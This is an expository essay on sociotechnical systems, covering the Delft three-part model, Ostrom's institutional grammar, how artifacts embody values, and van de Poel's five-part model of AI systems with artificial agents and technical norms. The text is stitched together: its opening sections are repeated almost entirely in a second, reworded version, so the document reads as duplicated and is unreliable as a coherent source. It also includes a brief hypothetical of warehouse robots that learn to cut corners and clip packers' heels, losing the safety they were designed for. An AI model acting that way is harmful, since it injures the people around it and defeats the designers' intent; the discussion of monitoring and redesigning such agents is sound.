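# Artificial agents and technical norms in AI sociotechnical systems

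## The three-part model and what it means to embody a value

A sociotechnical system is one that needs hardware, human behaviour and social rules to work properly. In civil aviation, the usual example, aircraft and runways cannot transport anyone without pilots and air-traffic controllers, who in turn depend on licences, procedures and aviation law. Eric Trist, Ken Bamforth and Fred Emery coined the term around the Second World War at the Tavistock Institute in London, where they studied English coal miners, but they used it for a theory of how to organise work.

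Since 2004 a group of philosophers at Delft University of Technology has been working out what a sociotechnical system consists of. Their model has three kinds of part. Technical artifacts are physical objects designed for a function. Human agents are the people who operate, use and change the system. Institutions are the social rules, formal or informal, that guide those people. In 2020 Ibo van de Poel, a member of the group, proposed that AI systems contain two more kinds of part, artificial agents and technical norms. Artificial agents are computer or robot systems that act autonomously and adapt. Technical norms are rules that regulate these agents through code.

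The list of parts matters because people want AI systems to be safe or fair, and it is not obvious which parts of a system make it so. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Researchers have proposed many fairness metrics for such algorithms, and the metrics conflict, so somebody has to choose among them, considering who is most likely to suffer a wrong decision. Even with a well-chosen metric, two agencies could run identical software, one fairly and the other unfairly, because fairness also depends on whether civil servants may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal to someone independent.

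### Why people and rules count as parts

Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004), in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, which appeared in a journal two years later, started from a confusion in systems engineering. The Engineering Systems Division at MIT placed every engineering system in a space of three dimensions: technology, management and society. It called all three defining features of a system, but in the same document it called society the "context", a word that normally refers to what lies outside a system. It also allowed engineers to treat legal and economic factors as external for some purposes and internal for others. Kroes and colleagues distrust this flexibility. They ask whose purposes should decide what counts as external, and add that what engineers find practical to leave out tends to follow the existing division of labour between professions, which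 may itself be what is going wrong.

Their own rule is that a system includes anything that is necessary for its intended function and can be designed. The atmosphere is therefore not part of an aircraft system, because nobody designs it, even though an aircraft needs air to fly. The rule also excludes the colour of the seats, which can be designed but isn't needed for flight.

Kroes and colleagues then apply the rule at several scales and get different answers:

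| | Works without agents inside it | Needs agents inside it |
|---|---|---|
| **Works without social institutions** | tire of the landing gear | airplane |
| **Needs social institutions** | ? | civil aviation |

A tire does its job without anyone performing a task inside it. An airplane, as a means of transport, is incomplete without a pilot, so its engineers have to allow for what pilots can do. Civil aviation also needs check-in staff, controllers and maintenance crews, as well as arrangements for training and licensing these people, insuring flights and regulating airlines. Without these arrangements, flights would stop, or at least stop working as they do now. People design many of the arrangements too, though the designers are more often lawyers and policy makers than engineers. By the rule, the arrangements are therefore parts of the system.

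The question mark appears in the original table. The authors give no example of a system that relies on social institutions but contains no agents, and in 2004 it was hard to think of one.

Kroes and colleagues argue against counting only the hardware and treating the rest as context, because the hardware of civil aviation, taken alone, may not be a system at all. It is hard to see what technical relation holds between a luggage belt, a runway and a passenger booking system. A data network might now join them, but it carries the data it does because of rules about who may board with which bags, so explaining the connection still involves institutions. The argument seems right against the hardware-only view. It gives less guidance on where the system ends, since banks and schools are also necessary for aviation in some sense, and Kroes and colleagues do mention banks.

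In *Modelling infrastructures as socio-technical systems*, Ottens, Franssen and colleagues (2006) examined a 1998 engineering standard from the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, using intelligent transportation systems as their test case. They found that systems engineers already counted human actors, along with technical elements, as parts of a system, but treated social elements only as context. The Delft model's new claim was therefore mainly that rules are parts of the system too.

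The model also differs from an older one that it resembles. The historian Thomas Hughes described power networks as seamless webs of social and technical elements, and several scholars after him treated people and things as similar nodes in one network. Kroes and colleagues think a model that treats hardware, people and rules alike cannot show how they affect one another. Hardware behaves according to causal laws, people act on intentions, and rules are neither kind of thing. Because the model separates these parts, it later becomes a real question whether a piece of software belongs with the hardware or needs its own category.

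### Artifacts with two natures, people with four roles

On the Delft view, even a simple artifact involves people. An artifact has a physical structure, which physics can describe, and a function, which it cannot, because a function exists only where somebody wants something done. Kroes and colleagues call this the dual nature of technical artifacts. They develop the idea by correcting Herbert Simon, who wrote that a sundial depends on its environment because it works only in sunny climates. They answer that people, not sunshine, make a stick into a sundial, by using the stick and its shadow to order events.

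A use plan links an artifact's structure to its purpose by describing how to use the artifact so that it fulfils its function. A user manual contains one, and for simpler things the plan is common knowledge. On this view, designers design the plan along with the object. The plan usually goes unnoticed, and engineers speak of a function as if it were a property like weight. People notice the plan when something goes wrong. Suppose someone uses a screwdriver as a chisel, hits it with a hammer, and the shaft snaps and injures him. The maker will say that this was improper use. Now suppose that the shaft had a flaw and would have snapped on the first screw as well. Inspecting the metal will reveal the flaw, but not whether chiselling was a proper use of the tool. That depends on what the designers or the users intended, and perhaps on what convention allows.

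People can relate to a system of such artifacts in four ways. Some perform a sub-function inside it, as a pilot or a controller does. Some use it for their own ends, which gives it its function. Some design it or set the norms that designers must meet. Others redesign it while also working in it. One person can have several of these roles at once. For example, a woman who drives herself to work is part of the transport system as its driver and outside it as its user.

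Kroes and colleagues' point about the pilot matters more now than it did in 2004. A pilot performs a sub-function of the system that engineered hardware could in principle perform instead, if the aircraft were redesigned around it. Users can't be replaced in this way, and it would be absurd, they write, to replace the passengers with "auto-passengers". Replacing designers, the people who decide what a system is for, with hardware would make as little sense.

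Under the three-part model, a machine that replaces the pilot can only be a technical artifact. That is easy to accept for a simple autopilot, which holds a heading and an altitude according to its use plan, but harder for a machine that changes its own behaviour while in use. Van de Poel wanted the category of artificial agents for such machines.

A controller who performs a sub-function may also help redesign the system from within, for instance by working out a better procedure and getting colleagues to adopt it. Kroes and colleagues regard this double role as a decisive break with traditional engineering, in which the designers stand outside the system and finish before use begins. A machine that replaces the controller in the sub-function does not take over this redesign work unless somebody builds that in as well. The loss could be large, because systems that include people generally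 grow gradually, module by module, without anyone designing the whole, as Franssen writes in a later chapter on operator roles in sociotechnical systems.

### Institutions and their grammar

The Delft model uses "institution" in a sense from political science, to mean a rule rather than an organisation such as a school or a hospital. In the standard account, *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Crawford and Ostrom view institutions as lasting regularities in what people do, in situations structured by rules, norms, shared strategies and the physical world. Their grammar breaks any statement of such a regularity into at most five components, whose letters form the name ADICO. The attributes (A) specify the people to whom the statement applies. The deontic operator (D) is a "may", a "must" or a "must not". The aim (I, from the second letter) is the action or outcome. The conditions (C) specify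 when and where the statement applies, and the "or else" (O) is the sanction for a breach.

How many components a statement has determines its type. Ostrom's own examples, which Watkins and Westphal (2015), in *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements*, parse into the grammar, cover the three types:

| Type | A | D | I | C | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared strategy | the person who placed a phone call | | calls back | when the line drops | |
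| Norm | you | must | clean up your own mess | if you use the microwave | |
| Rule | all villagers | must not | let their animals trample | the irrigation channels | or the owner pays a fine |

Ostrom uses "or else" to mean a sanction that exists only because people made a rule and enforce it, such as the village's fine. Other consequences don't count. A trampled irrigation channel leaks whether or not the village has a rule. With norms, the pressure comes from shame or other people's disapproval. With the dropped phone call, there is no pressure at all. If both people call back, both find the line busy, so everyone benefits from a settled way of deciding who calls.

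The grammar can be hard to apply to real behaviour. Watkins and Westphal used it on 80 interviews with people who restore oak woodland around Chicago. Their respondents told stories about how things got done and how they felt about it, but hardly anyone stated a rule. The usual practice of tagging passages with software failed because one rule might be scattered over several interviews, so the two researchers had to reconstruct the statements by hand. They found many norms, which strongly guided people. Even written law can be hard to sort. When other researchers coded two pieces of American legislation, they got mostly norms because they counted a sanction only where the text spelled one out.

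Researchers still apply the grammar to written rules, and they still simplify it to suit their material. *Governance in Practice* (2026) applies it to the documents in which open-source software projects set out who may do what. For each role, the paper records the scope, privileges, obligations and criteria for promotion or demotion, rather than parsing every sentence into five components.

An institution can guide people even if nobody has written it down, and with or without a penalty, which is the useful point for the Delft model. Kroes and colleagues also note that a rule may govern behaviour directly, or indirectly through hardware that designers have built it into. They mention the indirect route in passing and do not say whether a rule built into a machine is still an institution.

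### How a thing can embody a value

Listing a system's parts does not settle whether any of them can have a value. Many people think that artifacts cannot. The American gun lobby's version of this view is "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", and the philosopher Joseph Pitt has defended the view too. Pitt's challenge, as Miller presents it in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, is to point to the value in the drawing of a road bridge. The drawing gives the clearance under the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and neither looks like a value. Miller answers that we can sometimes read the values directly because designers write them down. The design documents for one programming game for girls, for example, named gender equity and autonomy as aims. This is a fair answer to the claim that values leave no trace, but a design document is evidence of what the designers wanted, which they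 may not have achieved.

Van de Poel and Kroes (2014), in *Can Technology Embody Values?*, a chapter of the collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, ask what it means for something to be valuable. Philosophers disagree about whether values give us reasons or reasons give rise to values, but nearly all of them accept that if a thing is valuable, people have reasons to respond to it favourably, such as by wanting, protecting or admiring it. People can also have such reasons when a thing has no value. If I promise to give you a worthless object tomorrow, my promise gives me a reason to guard it tonight. A reason of this sort is evidence of value only when it comes from the thing itself.

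An artifact's function is part of what it is, and that function depends on human purposes, so "the thing itself" includes more than the physical object. Van de Poel and Kroes therefore count the properties that designers put into the artifact and leave out those that it acquires from a particular setting. The rarity that may make a 1920s car valuable doesn't count, for example, because nobody designed the car to be rare. (Miller's summary of the chapter is narrower because it mentions only physical properties, whereas the chapter also counts the designers' intentions.) The values at issue are ones that people care about for their own sake, such as safety or human well-being, rather than mere usefulness. That a knife is good for cutting gives you no reason to do anything unless you have a reason to cut.

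The account is most convincing when applied to a sea dike. The dike's function is to keep the land behind it from flooding, which is almost the same as keeping the people there safe. Engineers also follow legal norms based on safety, so the dike embodies safety.

The designers of a bread knife intended it only for cutting, so it does not embody health, although bread keeps people alive, or killing, although people can kill with it. A badly designed pacemaker fails to embody the value its designers did intend. They meant it to save lives, and we may admire them for that, but if it is more likely to kill the patient, we have no reason to value the device itself.

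Two conditions come out of these cases. An artifact embodies a value if

1. its designed properties have the potential to achieve or contribute to the value, under appropriate circumstances, and
2. its designers designed it for that value.

Van de Poel and Kroes then add that the artifact must be conducive to the value because its designers designed it for that value. This rules out artifacts that serve the value by luck. A lawnmower might have a useless guard that its makers added to protect fingers, and a motor they chose to save money that stalls on anything thicker than grass. The mower meets both of the earlier conditions, since it was designed for safety and is safe, but it does not embody safety because its safety does not result from the makers' efforts to make it safe.

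An artifact can embody a value that is not part of its function. A chemical plant's function is to make chemicals, but it can also embody safety if its engineers designed it to make accidents unlikely and succeeded. The account applies to bad ends too. In a well-known story, Langdon Winner says that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over the parkways on Long Island to keep buses, and with them many Black New Yorkers, from reaching the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but if it is true, the bridges embody racism, even though their only function was to carry one road over another.

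In a footnote, van de Poel and Kroes say that the conditions are sufficient and leave open whether they are also necessary. If they are only sufficient, the fact that the bread knife fails one of them does not show that it lacks a value. The verdict on the pacemaker has independent support, because values are linked to reasons, and where there is no reason for a favourable response there is no value. I see no equally firm support for the design condition. Later work that applies the account to AI systems treats both conditions as necessary, and critics have attacked the design condition.

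## The three-part model and what it means to embody a value

A sociotechnical system is a system that needs hardware, human behaviour and social rules to work properly. Civil aviation is the usual example. Aircraft and runways need pilots and air-traffic controllers, who in turn depend on licences, procedures and aviation law. Eric Trist, Ken Bamforth and Fred Emery coined the term at the Tavistock Institute in London around the Second World War, while studying English coal miners. They used it for a different subject, a theory of how to organise work.

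Since the early 2000s, a group of philosophers at Delft University of Technology has been developing a model of sociotechnical systems that has three kinds of parts. Technical artifacts are physical objects designed for a function. Human agents are the people who operate, use and change the system. Institutions are the social rules, formal or informal, that guide those people. In 2020 a member of the group, Ibo van de Poel, proposed that AI systems contain two more kinds of parts, artificial agents and technical norms. Artificial agents are computer or robot systems that act autonomously and adapt. Technical norms are rules that regulate these agents through code.

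The list of parts matters because people want AI systems to be safe or fair, and it is not obvious which part of a system would make it so. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, give the example of an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Researchers have proposed many conflicting fairness metrics for such algorithms, so somebody has to choose among them by considering who is most likely to suffer from a wrong decision. Even with a well-chosen metric, two agencies could run identical software but only one might use it fairly. Fairness also depends on whether civil servants may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency puts more weight on catching fraud or on avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal to someone independent.

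### Why people and rules count as parts

*Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems* (Kroes, Franssen and colleagues, 2004), which appeared in a journal two years later, starts from a confusion in systems engineering. The Engineering Systems Division at MIT described every engineering system along three dimensions: technology, management and society. It called all three defining features of a system, but in the same document it called society the "context", which normally means what lies outside the system. It also allowed engineers to treat legal and economic factors as external for some purposes and internal for others. Kroes and colleagues distrust that latitude. They ask whose purposes should decide, and they add that what engineers find practical to leave out tends to follow the existing division of labour between professions, which may itself be what is going wrong.

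Their own rule is that a system includes anything that is necessary for its intended function and can be designed. An aircraft needs air to fly, but nobody designs the atmosphere, so the atmosphere is not part of the system. The colour of the seats can be designed, but it is also excluded because the aircraft doesn't need it to fly.

Kroes and colleagues then apply the rule at several scales and get different answers:

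| | Works without agents inside it | Needs agents inside it |
|---|---|---|
| **Works without social institutions** | tire of the landing gear | airplane |
| **Needs social institutions** | ? | civil aviation |

A tire does its job without anyone performing a task inside it, but an airplane is incomplete as a means of transport without a pilot, and its engineers have to allow for what pilots can do. Civil aviation also needs check-in staff, controllers and maintenance crews, as well as arrangements for training and licensing these people, insuring flights and regulating airlines. People design many of these arrangements too, though the designers are more often lawyers and policy makers than engineers. Without the arrangements, civil aviation would stop, or at least stop working as it does now, so by the rule they are parts of the system.

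The question mark in the table is from the original paper, which gives no example of a system that runs on social institutions without agents. The case is odd because a social rule needs somebody to follow it.

Kroes and colleagues argue that the hardware of civil aviation, taken alone, may not be a system at all, which counts against treating everything else as mere context. No technical relation obviously connects a luggage belt, a runway and a passenger booking system. Even if a data network now joins them, it carries the data it does because of rules about who may board with which bags, so explaining the connection still requires institutions. The argument seems right against the hardware-only view, but it gives less guidance on where the system ends, since banks and schools are also necessary for aviation in some sense, and Kroes and colleagues do mention banks.

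In *Modelling infrastructures as socio-technical systems*, Ottens, Franssen and colleagues (2006) examined a 1998 standard from the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, using intelligent transportation systems as their test case. They found that systems engineers already counted both technical elements and human actors as parts of a system, but saw social elements only as context. So the new claim in the Delft model was mainly about rules.

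The model also differs from an older one that it resembles. The historian Thomas Hughes had described power networks as seamless webs of social and technical elements, and other scholars treated people and things as similar nodes in one network. Kroes and colleagues think this hides important differences between the parts. Hardware behaves according to causal laws, people act on intentions, and rules are neither hardware nor people. A model that treats them all alike cannot show how they affect one another. Distinguishing these kinds of parts later raises the question of whether software belongs with the hardware or needs its own category.

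### Artifacts with two natures, people with four roles

On the Delft view, even a simple artifact involves people. Physics can describe an artifact's physical structure but not its function, because a function exists only where somebody wants something done. Kroes and colleagues call this the dual nature of technical artifacts, and they develop the idea by correcting Herbert Simon, who had written that a sundial depends on its environment because it works only in sunny climates. They answer that people, not sunshine, make a stick and its shadow into a clock by using them to order events.

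A use plan connects an artifact's structure to its purpose by describing how to use the artifact so that it fulfils its function. A user manual contains one, and for simpler things the plan is common knowledge. On this view, designers design the plan along with the object. The plan mostly goes unnoticed until something goes wrong, and engineers speak of a function as if it were a property like weight. Suppose someone uses a screwdriver as a chisel, hits it with a hammer, and the shaft snaps and injures him. The maker will say that this was improper use. Now suppose that the shaft had a flaw and would have snapped on the first screw as well. Inspecting the metal would reveal the flaw, but not whether chiselling was a proper use of the tool. That depends on what the designers or the users intended, and perhaps on what convention allows.

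People can relate to a system of such artifacts in four ways. Some perform a sub-function inside it, as a pilot or a controller does. Some use it for their own ends, which gives the system its function. Some design it or set the norms that designers must meet. Others redesign it from within while doing a job in it. One person can have several of these roles at once. For example, a woman who drives herself to work is both a driver within the transport system and a user outside it.

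Kroes and colleagues point out that a pilot performs a sub-function that engineered hardware could in principle perform instead, if somebody redesigned the aircraft around it. This point matters more now than it did in 2004. Users can't be replaced in the same way, and they write that it would be absurd to replace the passengers with "auto-passengers". It makes as little sense to replace the designers who draw up the specifications with hardware.

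In the three-part model, a machine that replaces the pilot can only be a technical artifact. That is easy to accept for a simple autopilot, which holds a heading and an altitude according to its use plan, but harder for a machine that changes its own behaviour in service. Van de Poel wanted the category of artificial agents for machines of this second kind.

A controller who performs a sub-function may also help redesign the system from within, for instance by working out a better procedure and getting colleagues to adopt it. Kroes and colleagues regard this double role as a decisive break with traditional engineering, in which the designers stand outside the system. A machine that takes over the controller's sub-function does not take over the job of improving procedures unless somebody builds that in too. The loss could be large, because such systems depend on piecemeal change. Franssen,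 in a later chapter on operator roles in sociotechnical systems, notes that nobody designs the whole of a system that includes people, and that such a system grows gradually, module by module.

### Institutions and their grammar

In the Delft model, an institution is a rule, not an organisation such as a school or a hospital. This usage comes from political science, where Crawford and Ostrom set out the standard account in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995). They view institutions as lasting regularities in what people do, in situations structured by rules, norms, shared strategies and the physical world. Their grammar breaks any statement of such a regularity into at most five components, abbreviated ADICO. The attributes (A) are the people the statement applies to. The deontic operator (D) is a "may", a "must" or a "must not". The aim (I, from its second letter) is the action or outcome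 the statement is about. The conditions (C) are when and where the statement applies, and the "or else" (O) is the sanction for a breach.

Which components a statement has determines its type. Ostrom's own examples, which Watkins and Westphal (2015), in *People Don’t Talk in Institutional Statements*, parse into the grammar, show the difference:

| Type | A | D | I | C | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
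| Shared strategy | the person who placed a phone call | | calls back | when the line drops | |
| Norm | you | must | clean up your own mess | if you use the microwave | |
| Rule | all villagers | must not | let their animals trample | the irrigation channels | or the owner pays a fine |

Ostrom uses "or else" to mean a sanction that people create and enforce through a rule, such as a village's fine for trampling an irrigation channel. The leak from a trampled channel is a consequence but not a sanction, because it happens whether or not the village has a rule. Norms rely on shame or other people's disapproval. Neither is needed to settle who calls back after a dropped phone call, because if both people call at once, both find the line busy, so a settled way of doing it suits everyone.

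The grammar looks tidier than the behaviour it describes. Watkins and Westphal applied it to 80 interviews with people who restore oak woodland around Chicago. Their respondents told stories about how things got done and how they felt about it, rather than listing rules. The pieces of one statement could be scattered across several interviews, so the usual practice of tagging passages with software failed, and the researchers had to reconstruct the statements by hand. They found many norms, which guided people strongly. Even written law can be hard to classify. When other researchers coded two pieces of American legislation, they got mostly norms because they counted a sanction only where the text spelled one out.

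Researchers still apply the grammar to written rules, and they still simplify it to suit the material. *Governance in Practice* (2026) applies it to the documents in which open-source software projects set out who may do what. For each role, the paper records the scope, privileges, obligations and criteria for promotion or demotion, rather than parsing every sentence into five components.

It is useful for the Delft model that an institution can guide people even if no one has written it down, and with or without a penalty. Kroes and colleagues also note that a rule may govern behaviour directly, or indirectly when designers translate it into hardware. They mention the translation into hardware only in passing, and leave open whether a rule built into a machine is still an institution.

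### How a thing can embody a value

The list of parts leaves open whether any of them can have a value. Many people think that artifacts cannot. The American gun lobby puts this view as "Guns don't kill people, people kill people," and the philosopher Joseph Pitt has defended it. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* describes Pitt's challenge to find the value in the drawing of a road bridge. The drawing gives numbers for the clearance under the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and neither looks like a value. Miller answers that designers sometimes write their values down. For example, the documents for one programming game for girls named gender equity and autonomy as aims. This is a fair answer to the claim that values leave no trace, but a design document is evidence of what the designers wanted, which they may not have achieved.

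In *Can Technology Embody Values?*, a chapter of *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, Van de Poel and Kroes (2014) ask what it is for anything to be valuable. Philosophers disagree about whether values give rise to reasons or reasons give rise to values, but all sides seem to accept that if a thing is valuable, people have reasons to respond favourably to it, for example by wanting, protecting or admiring it. People can also have such reasons when the thing is not valuable. Someone who has promised to give a friend an object tomorrow has a reason to guard it tonight even if it is worthless, because the reason comes from the promise. Such a reason is evidence of value only when it comes from the thing itself.

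For an artifact, "the thing itself" includes its function, which depends on human purposes, as well as the physical object. Van de Poel and Kroes therefore count the properties that designers put into the artifact and leave out those it acquires from a particular setting. A car from the 1920s may be valuable because few others survive, but its rarity doesn't count because nobody designed the car to be rare. (Miller's summary of the chapter refers to the artifact's own physical properties, which is too narrow because the chapter also counts the designers' intentions.) The chapter also excludes mere usefulness. That a knife cuts well gives people a reason to act only if they already have a reason to cut. The values at issue are ones that people care about for their own sake, such as safety or human well-being.

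The account is most convincing for a sea dike. The dike's function is to keep the land behind it from flooding, which is almost the same as keeping the people there safe. Engineers also design dikes to meet legal norms based on safety, so the dike embodies safety.

A bread knife does not embody health, although bread keeps people alive, because its designers intended it only for cutting. For the same reason, it does not embody killing, although it can be used to kill. A badly designed pacemaker fails in the opposite way. Its designers meant it to save lives, and patients may admire them for that, but nobody has a reason to cherish the device if it is more likely to kill than to save.

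Two conditions come out of these cases. An artifact embodies a value if

1. its designed properties have the potential to achieve or contribute to the value, under appropriate circumstances, and
2. its designers designed it for that value.

Van de Poel and Kroes then link the two conditions by requiring that the artifact be conducive to the value because its designers designed it for that value. This excludes artifacts that serve the value only by luck. Suppose a lawnmower's makers add a guard to protect fingers, but the guard is useless. The mower is safe only because the cheap motor they chose to save money stalls on anything thicker than grass. The mower meets both conditions, since its makers designed it for safety and it is safe, but it does not embody safety because their efforts to make it safe had no effect.

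An artifact can embody a value that isn't part of its function. A chemical plant's function is to make chemicals, but it can also embody safety if its engineers designed it to make accidents unlikely and succeeded. Artifacts can embody bad values too. Langdon Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over the parkways on Long Island so that buses, and with them many Black New Yorkers, could not reach the beaches. Historians dispute this story, but if it is true, the bridges embody racism, even though their only function was to carry one road over another.

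Van de Poel and Kroes say in a footnote that the conditions are sufficient, and that it remains to be seen whether they are also necessary. This matters because failing a merely sufficient condition does not show that the bread knife lacks a value. The verdict on the pacemaker has independent support from the link between values and reasons, which implies that there is no value where there is no reason for a favourable response. The design condition has no support as firm as that, and it is the condition that critics have since attacked.

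The model distinguishes three values, which can differ. The intended value is the one designers aim for. The embodied value is the one the artifact has the potential to achieve because of its design. The realized value is the one people actually get when they use it. The bad pacemaker has an intended value but no embodied one. A speed bump embodies traffic safety, but it doesn't bring about safety if someone lays it across a racing track to test the drivers' skill.

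An embodied value is a potential, so nobody can observe it directly. One could infer it from the values that an artifact realizes in many different settings. Van de Poel and Kroes also suggest a shortcut, which is to identify it with the value that results when people use the artifact properly, according to its use plan. Engineers can check that. The chapter admits two weaknesses in this shortcut. Proper use may realize somewhat different values in different places. And since the designers write the use plan, they could write one that no real user would follow, then claim that their product embodies whatever value they like. Van de Poel and Kroes reply that embodying a value only under such a plan would hardly be relevant, and that designers have a duty to anticipate how people will really behave and to keep monitoring use afterwards.

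The proper use of a dike or a bread knife is fairly clear. Ten years earlier, Kroes and colleagues had doubted that the idea of proper use makes sense for an airport or for civil aviation as a whole. The people with a stake in such a system have different views of what it is for, and none of them can impose a view on the others. Civil aviation has no use plan, but it does have many institutions, so testing a whole system for embodied values will probably mean asking what happens when people follow those institutions.

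## Van de Poel's five-part model of AI systems

Codes of ethics for AI list values that AI systems should respect. In 2019, for example, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI named respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Van de Poel's 2020 paper asks how to check whether a particular system respects such values. Asking the designers about their intentions is not enough, because the system may not do what they intended. Observed outcomes can also mislead. If a self-driving car kills someone, the cause may be misuse or freak circumstances, so one accident is not enough to call the car unsafe. Van de Poel therefore looks for embodied values, and extends the 2014 account of artifacts to the other parts of an AI system.

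Van de Poel wants the extended account to connect values to design, to treat AI as a sociotechnical system, and to keep people distinct from machines. The last aim is partly moral, because he argues that a theory can do justice to human autonomy only by distinguishing it from whatever autonomy a robot has. This aim explains part of the extension that a reader might attribute to machine learning.

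In a hypothetical warehouse, robots carry shelves to human packers, and each robot learns from experience which routes are quick. The packers wear electronic tags. A staff rule forbids anyone to enter the robot aisles without a tag, and a software rule makes robots slow down near a tagged person. In van de Poel's model, the shelves and tags are technical artifacts, the packers are human agents, the staff rule is an institution, the robots are artificial agents, and the slow-down rule is a technical norm.

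### Agents without intentions

Van de Poel sorts the parts by the kind of explanation they call for:

| | Intentional | Physical-causal |
|---|---|---|
| **Artifacts** | technical artifacts | technical artifacts |
| **Agents** | human agents | artificial agents |
| **Rules** | institutions | technical norms |

Technical artifacts belong in both columns because of their dual nature. A packer without a tag stays out of the aisle because she knows the rule and has reasons to keep it, whereas a robot slows down because a signal changes the current in its motor. Van de Poel holds that the robot's behaviour isn't intentional, though it may look that way, and notes that philosophers such as Daniel Dennett disagree.

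Van de Poel takes his criteria for artificial agency, which don't require intentions, from Floridi and Sanders (2004), *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. Floridi and Sanders call a system interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. A basic thermostat is only interactive. Adding a timer that starts the boiler at six every morning makes it autonomous in this thin sense. It becomes adaptable if it also records when people get up and uses that record to revise the six o'clock rule.

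For Floridi and Sanders, all of this is relative to a "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to describe. The residents see a thermostat whose rules change. An engineer with the source code can describe the waking time as one more stored number, updated by a procedure that never changes, so at her level the thermostat isn't adaptable.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use this gap between the user's view and the designer's view to criticise Floridi and Sanders. They imagine an agent controlled by a table, which the agent may or may not be able to modify. They argue that, from the designer's view, an agent that cannot modify its table is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if the agent can modify the whole table, they think the designer still has a strong moral responsibility.

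In a later chapter, *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) gives his own definitions of the three properties. He calls an artificial agent autonomous if it can adapt its behaviour without interference from its environment, particularly from people, and interactive if it can act on its environment and pick up signals from it. He considers an agent with both properties adaptive, because it can adjust its own functioning to those signals.

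These definitions are looser than the originals. If "adjusting its own functioning" includes switching on the boiler when the room is cold, the basic thermostat is an artificial agent, and so is almost any control device. The category is much smaller if the phrase means revising the rules. Van de Poel needs the smaller category because he is worried about systems that develop in ways nobody foresaw.

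Floridi and Sanders conclude that machines can be moral agents. They propose a threshold on the observable features of an agent's actions. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if some action violates it, whether or not it has free will, mental states or responsibility. By this standard, animals and organisations can be moral agents too. Van de Poel finds this use of "moral agent" misleading and cites Johnson and Miller's *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008) in support. He says that moral agency in philosophy is restricted to beings with characteristics such as intentionality, free will and consciousness, which he doesn't expect machines to acquire in the foreseeable future.

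This disagreement is partly about a word, since Floridi and Sanders themselves separate morality from responsibility. But the choice of word can have consequences. If a warehouse robot injures a packer, an accident report that names the robot as the agent at fault may leave out the people who designed it and set its delivery targets.

Van de Poel compares the parts that can act, or that people act with, as follows:

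| Part | Does it embody values? | Can it embed them elsewhere? | Does it act on its own and adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical artifact** | yes | no | no |
| **Human agent** | no | yes | yes |
| **Artificial agent** | yes | no | yes |

Van de Poel says it would be a category mistake to claim that people embody values, because nobody designed them. People have values and can embed them in the things they make. An artificial agent can embody a value that its designers gave it, but it cannot embed values in other things, because embedding requires an intention. It seems to follow that if a program writes another program, any value the new program embodies must come from a person.

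People also bring their own values to work. A packer acts on these as well as on the values in the staff rules and the equipment, and the outcome may match none of them. Designers can see her as a liability because she may depart from her instructions, but this lets her improvise when something happens that they did not foresee.

### How an artificial agent gains and loses values

Whether an artificial agent embodies values depends on how people design it. Van de Poel uses four types of agent from Moor's (2006) *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*.

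| Moor's type | What it is | Does it embody values? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | has ethical effects, as software does when it affects privacy | no, because the effects don't come from deliberate design choices |
| Implicit ethical agent | has built-in constraints that make it safe or reliable, as a cash machine or an autopilot does | yes, if the design works |
| Explicit ethical agent | represents ethical principles and reasons about them | it depends on where the principles come from |
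| Full ethical agent | also has consciousness, free will and intentionality | no such machine exists |

Whether explicit ethical agents embody values depends on how they are designed. If designers work top-down, they start from an ethical theory or a list of values, and the agent typically embodies some of them. If they work bottom-up, the agent embodies no values at the start. It learns them from its surroundings, and may learn bad values as easily as good ones.

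Adaptation can help an agent keep serving a value when circumstances change, but it can also make the agent stop serving that value. Van de Poel says an agent disembodies a value if it originally embodied the value but adapts itself so that it is no longer conducive to it under normal circumstances. Suppose the warehouse robots start out taking corners wide, as their designers intended, but then learn that cutting corners saves time and begin to clip people's heels. The robots have disembodied safety, even though the packers follow the same rules as before and the designers still want the robots to be safe. A badly designed pacemaker has not disembodied the value its makers had in mind, because it never embodied that value.

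Van de Poel suggests that designers either restrict how an agent can adapt, or monitor it and redesign it when necessary. Explicit ethical agents might do better than implicit ones, because a designer could protect a value that the agent represents, and the agent might work out what that value requires in a new setting. He is cautious about both advantages, because philosophers don't agree on the right ethical theory and relying on such machines could undermine people's moral autonomy and responsibility.

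Moor's examples do not correspond exactly to van de Poel's categories. Moor's implicit ethical agents include cash machines, but an ordinary cash machine doesn't revise its own rules, so it is a technical artifact in the five-part model. It can break down, but it can't disembody values, because only implicit ethical agents that adapt can do so.

### Rules for people and rules for machines

Van de Poel applies the 2014 account to institutions with little change. An institution embodies a value if it is conducive to the value because people designed it for that value. "Conducive" here means that the value is achieved or respected when all the relevant agents follow the rule under appropriate conditions. The Dutch rule that drivers must keep to the right or pay a fine embodies traffic safety. A rule can embody a value that it doesn't realize, for instance if hardly anyone follows it.

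The design can be minimal, as when pedestrians in busy city centres keep to the right of the pavement. Perhaps nobody decided that they should, but people adopt the habit at least partly because it is convenient. Van de Poel counts this as design, though he puts the word in quotation marks, and concludes that the habit embodies something like convenience.

He thinks machines cannot follow institutions directly, because institutions are social constructs that machines cannot perceive. People, for their part, don't execute code. Each kind of rule can still reach the other kind of agent indirectly:

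| | Institutions | Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Human agents** | directly, through social expectations | indirectly, when a design encourages or discourages some behaviour |
| **Artificial agents** | only indirectly, when people translate institutions into technical norms | directly, through technical norms |

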